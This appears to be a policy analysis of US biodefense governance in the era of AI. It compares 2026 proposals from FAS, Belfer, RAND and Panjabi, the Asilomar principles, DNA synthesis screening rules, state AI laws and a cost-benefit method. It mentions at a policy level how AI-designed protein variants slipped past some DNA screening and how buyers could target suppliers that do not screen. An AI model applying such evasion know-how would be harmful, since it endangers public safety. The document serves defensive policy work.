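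The workshop's participants favoured several strategies, each suited to particular sectors and attackers, but also regretted the loss of central coordination. The two positions are compatible. Departments could share hospitals, vaccine development and general disease monitoring, and leave attribution, weapons intelligence and AI testing to specialists. One senior official would need to see all the budgets and have the authority to bring nuclear and biological staff together in a crisis. This arrangement would preserve expertise better than a merger, but only if the official used that authority.

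### The strategy in force

The 2022 National Biodefense Strategy, which updated the 2018 version, was still the latest in September 2026. The Atlantic Council wants the White House to revise it and the Pentagon to update its 2023 review of biological threats.

The administration has meanwhile changed several policies that supported the strategy. It revoked a 2023 executive order on AI that called for stronger biological safeguards. On 20 July 2026 it approved new rules on dangerous biological research to replace a 2024 policy, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Some scientists find the new rules vague and fear they will obstruct legitimate work.

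The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Council on Strategic Risks found biodefense spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in Trump's first year back in office, with further cuts proposed. A White House official said the administration's commitment was clear and the Biden-era policy had been inadequate.

### Four plans and their evidence

Four proposals published between May and October 2026 would change different parts of this system.

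| Proposal | Main change | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists (FAS), May | Government staff who can test AI systems and oversee their use | Expert workshops and published research |
| Belfer Center, August | New federal laws, monitoring and emergency capacity | Lessons from COVID-19 and consultation with specialists |
| RAND, August | Nine layers of defence against AI-enabled attack | Analysis of different kinds of attacker |
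| Panjabi, October | Warning signs agreed in advance, each tied to an action | Experience in the White House |

The Federation of American Scientists starts with what it calls a foundation: technical staff in government, experts who can help in an emergency, and channels for sharing warnings with AI companies and other governments. Five pillars rest on it:

1. Test AI systems and watch for dangerous new abilities.
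2. Secure the models and control access to them.
3. Set rules for using AI in high-risk settings, such as military decisions and biological design.
4. Favour defensive uses of AI over those that help attackers.
5. Prepare institutions to cope when prevention fails.

The pillars are not listed in order of importance, and FAS accepts that the value of each depends on how AI develops. Careful purchasing and better evidence matter most if AI proves overhyped, while early warning and model security become more urgent if AI systems become more autonomous. FAS also warns that testing can turn into "dashboard theater" if nobody acts on the results.

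The Belfer Center's plan relies more on legislation. Sherwood-Randall's team would require developers to test advanced models before release and report incidents afterwards. The plan would also create a national system for monitoring sewage and sequencing any genetic material found in it, paid for by a dedicated fund. A reserve of biotechnology companies would help in an emergency, much as American airlines have agreed to lend aircraft to the military. The team also wants talks with China about the spread of AI-enabled biotechnology, modelled on earlier discussions of nuclear terrorism. The monitoring proposals are probably the best supported by evidence, because COVID-19 exposed failures in the existing system. The proposed AI rules depend more on disputed estimates of uplift.

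RAND's nine measures aim to control access to dangerous information, keep materials from attackers, detect misuse and discourage people from attempting it. Owens reported that Steph Guerra, the lead author, was especially concerned about biological tools and data that anyone can download. Guerra wants tiered access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive datasets. Tiered access would slow some research, particularly for scientists without a well-known institution to vouch for them.

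Both FAS and RAND favour layered safeguards because any one can fail. If three independent safeguards each stop 70 per cent of attempts, only 2.7 per cent get past all three (0.3³). But if all three check against the same list of known pathogens, an agent missing from the list could get past every one. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists are not enough for DNA screening when novel organisms become easy to design, though it says designing them is still considerably beyond today's most advanced AI systems.

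Some layers are also much easier to introduce than others. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* (2026) recommends several that could plausibly work soon, including filters on biological design tools, rewards for people who report safety flaws, and better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment. Better enforcement would be useful even if AI turned out to make little difference.

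### Triggers for action

Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, wants governments to decide in advance which events should make them act. In 2023 the White House learned that H5N1 influenza had infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village. Officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. They compared data from nearby hospitals with data from earlier years, found nothing unusual, and did not brief the president. The rule stopped them from overreacting and would have made a real emergency harder to dismiss.

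Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, proposes three triggers for AI:

| Trigger | Paired action |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement | Independent testing of models before release |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing for biological design tools |
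| Proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work | Wider screening by DNA suppliers, automated laboratories and makers of benchtop DNA machines |

The triggers concern what people can do in a laboratory, which is a better guide to danger than whether a chatbot answers an alarming question. But the first two actions mostly help detect the trigger. Without tracing, for example, people might not know that AI had designed the sequence, so governments would need tracing before the trigger and some further response after it. The third pair is closer to the influenza example, though "greatly reduced" needs a number. A laboratory trial like the one with 153 beginners could provide one.

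Panjabi sits on the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which had already recommended watermarking and tracing. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), the Commission's July report, asserts that AI "fundamentally transforms the biological threat landscape". Panjabi is more restrained, noting that an attacker still needs DNA, equipment and a laboratory, and that governments can still strengthen controls on these.

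### The Asilomar Principles

The four plans concentrate on biology or on AI in general. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, address nuclear and biological weapons together. The seven principles, published on 18 June, say in brief that:

1. AI must strengthen barriers against the use of nuclear and biological weapons.
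2. Humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
3. Rules for AI must support nonproliferation and stability between rivals.
4. AI developers must assess risks before release and support stronger oversight as risks grow.
5. AI used to check compliance with weapons agreements must meet high standards of evidence, privacy and accountability.
6. Governance must include countries worldwide and reduce the incentives to seek weapons.
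7. AI must not enable disinformation about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

The conference's five-member Secretariat adopted the findings after discussions among more than 100 experts. The findings do not bind any government or company, and attending the conference did not amount to endorsing them. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, the organisers, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), call for a standing forum where developers and weapons experts decide together which new abilities need limits. Developers usually see those abilities first but may not understand their military importance.

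The fourth principle is the easiest to check, since an outsider could ask whether a developer assessed a model before releasing it. The second requires that auditors be able to examine the data and logic of AI that supports nuclear decisions. Governments could let cleared auditors do this, although the public would not see the results. Under the second principle, new warning and command systems should also enter service only if they are shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use. That would be much harder to prove, because nobody can directly measure such a small probability. The fifth includes standards that inspectors could turn into tests, such as whether they can trace where an AI system's data came from. The others mostly state aims, and would need more detailed commitments before anyone could judge whether a country had met them.

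### Laws, conditions and promises

The measures now in place have very different legal force. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Treaty in force since 1975 | Governments that have joined |
| California's SB 53 | State law in force | Developers of the most advanced AI |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | State laws taking effect at the start of 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced AI |
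| Federal DNA screening policy | Condition of federal research funding, being phased in | Federally funded researchers and suppliers that want their business |
| White House accord on AI | Voluntary agreement | Nobody by law |
| DNA screening for all buyers | Proposal before Congress | Nobody yet |

The federal policy on synthetic DNA appeared on 5 November 2026, more than a year after the deadline Trump had set. It requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from approved suppliers that verify customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. 王 (2026), summarising a report in *Science* in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, writes that the rules will phase in over 340 days, which takes them to October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

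According to the same article, the rules do not cover privately funded buyers, very short sequences or machines already in use. They also give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a lot of work without assured funding. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will still apply the same checks to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that people can alter pathogens without ordering new DNA, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

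The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to extend screening requirements beyond federal grantees, using existing text. According to Panjabi, a bipartisan Senate bill had not advanced since January. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes congressional gridlock as one of the main obstacles, but expects access to the American market to encourage screening abroad. A foreign supplier that wants to sell to American universities may find it simplest to screen every order.

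Even if most suppliers screen, attackers can still get what they need if they can find the ones that don't. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80 per cent did, and their checks always worked, a dangerous buyer who chose a supplier at random would be stopped four times out of five. A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would succeed every time. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep buyers from learning which suppliers might let an order through.

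Screening has to keep up with AI. Nabi describes a study in which Microsoft researchers used AI to design 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. Some screening programs missed many of them, although updated ones caught 97 per cent. Sherwood-Randall's team wants suppliers to screen sequences by what they do, not only by their similarity to those on a list.

State laws on AI mainly require disclosure. California's, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The frameworks must address catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois goes further by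 requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These laws make it easier to see whether companies follow their own frameworks, but they let the companies set most of the thresholds.

Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House accord in autumn 2026. It calls for internal monitoring, independent assessment and oversight by company boards. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they have standards to measure the companies against. Panjabi mainly objects that companies still decide when a risk is serious enough to act on.

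The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons regardless of how a government makes them, so it already covers a weapon designed with AI. But enforcement is weak because the treaty has no inspectors, and negotiations on a system for checking compliance collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. Buchanan and colleagues report that the Convention has been unable to resolve suspicions about its most powerful members, and that Russian disinformation has weakened it further. They would keep it and add other arrangements, including a trade association to represent biotechnology companies. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* also describes the treaty as poorly suited to the challenges of AI, partly because nobody knows how much harm the most advanced models could enable.

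### Choosing measures when the odds are disputed

Officials can often make a sensible decision about whether to adopt a measure without settling how likely an attack is. They can ask how likely an attack would have to be for the measure to be worth its cost. This break-even probability is the measure's cost divided by the harm it would prevent if an attack occurred.

In an invented example, a severe outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage. The government could spend $1 billion a year on monitoring sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, which would reduce the damage by $100 billion whatever the cause of the outbreak. Monitoring is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an outbreak is above 1 per cent. Alternatively, the government could restrict the biological abilities of AI models, which would also cost $1 billion a year, mostly in slower research, and would prevent half of the outbreaks that AI would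 otherwise add. Restrictions are worthwhile only if AI adds more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk.

Suppose the yearly chance of a severe natural outbreak is 2 per cent, and the yearly chance of a severe outbreak that people cause without AI's help is 0.3 per cent. The table compares two possible increases from AI, a small one and one of 1.2 percentage points. Experts in the 2025 forecasting study expected the larger increase if AI matched a team of virologists on a written test.

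| Measure | Yearly benefit if AI adds 0.1 points | Yearly benefit if AI adds 1.2 points | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $2.4 billion | $3.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Restrictions on AI models | $0.5 billion | $6 billion | $1 billion |

Monitoring is worthwhile in both cases, and it helps with natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks. Restrictions are a waste of money in the first case but the better investment in the second. An official unsure which case is true should choose restrictions if the second has more than a one in eleven chance of being right. Two people who put that chance at 20 and 80 per cent disagree strongly about AI, but on these figures they should both support restrictions.

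The result depends more on how well restrictions work. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that OpenAI tested leading Chinese models that anyone can download and found that they lacked similar protections. If attackers could switch to such a model, restrictions might prevent only a tenth of the added outbreaks. Their benefit in the second case would then fall from $6 billion to $1.2 billion, barely more than the cost. Similarly, monitoring prevents little damage if officials do not act on early warnings.

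FAS suggests asking what evidence would change a decision and whether it will arrive in time. A company can relax a filter that proves too strict, as Anthropic did in August, but it cannot recall a model or dataset that people have already downloaded. Caution before an open release is therefore easier to justify than keeping every filter in place indefinitely. Some measures against combined crises hardly need this analysis. For example, using an existing hotline to ask a nuclear rival about an outbreak takes almost no effort, so it would be worthwhile even if the danger were very small.

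Officials could also combine the break-even calculation with Panjabi's triggers. If a quarter of beginners in a repeat of the laboratory trial succeeded with AI and few did without it, the forecasting panel would put the outbreak risk at 0.7 per cent. That would be an increase of at least 0.4 percentage points over the panel's earlier estimates, which is twice the break-even figure in the example. A government could announce now that it would tighten restrictions after such a result, and then pay for the repeat.
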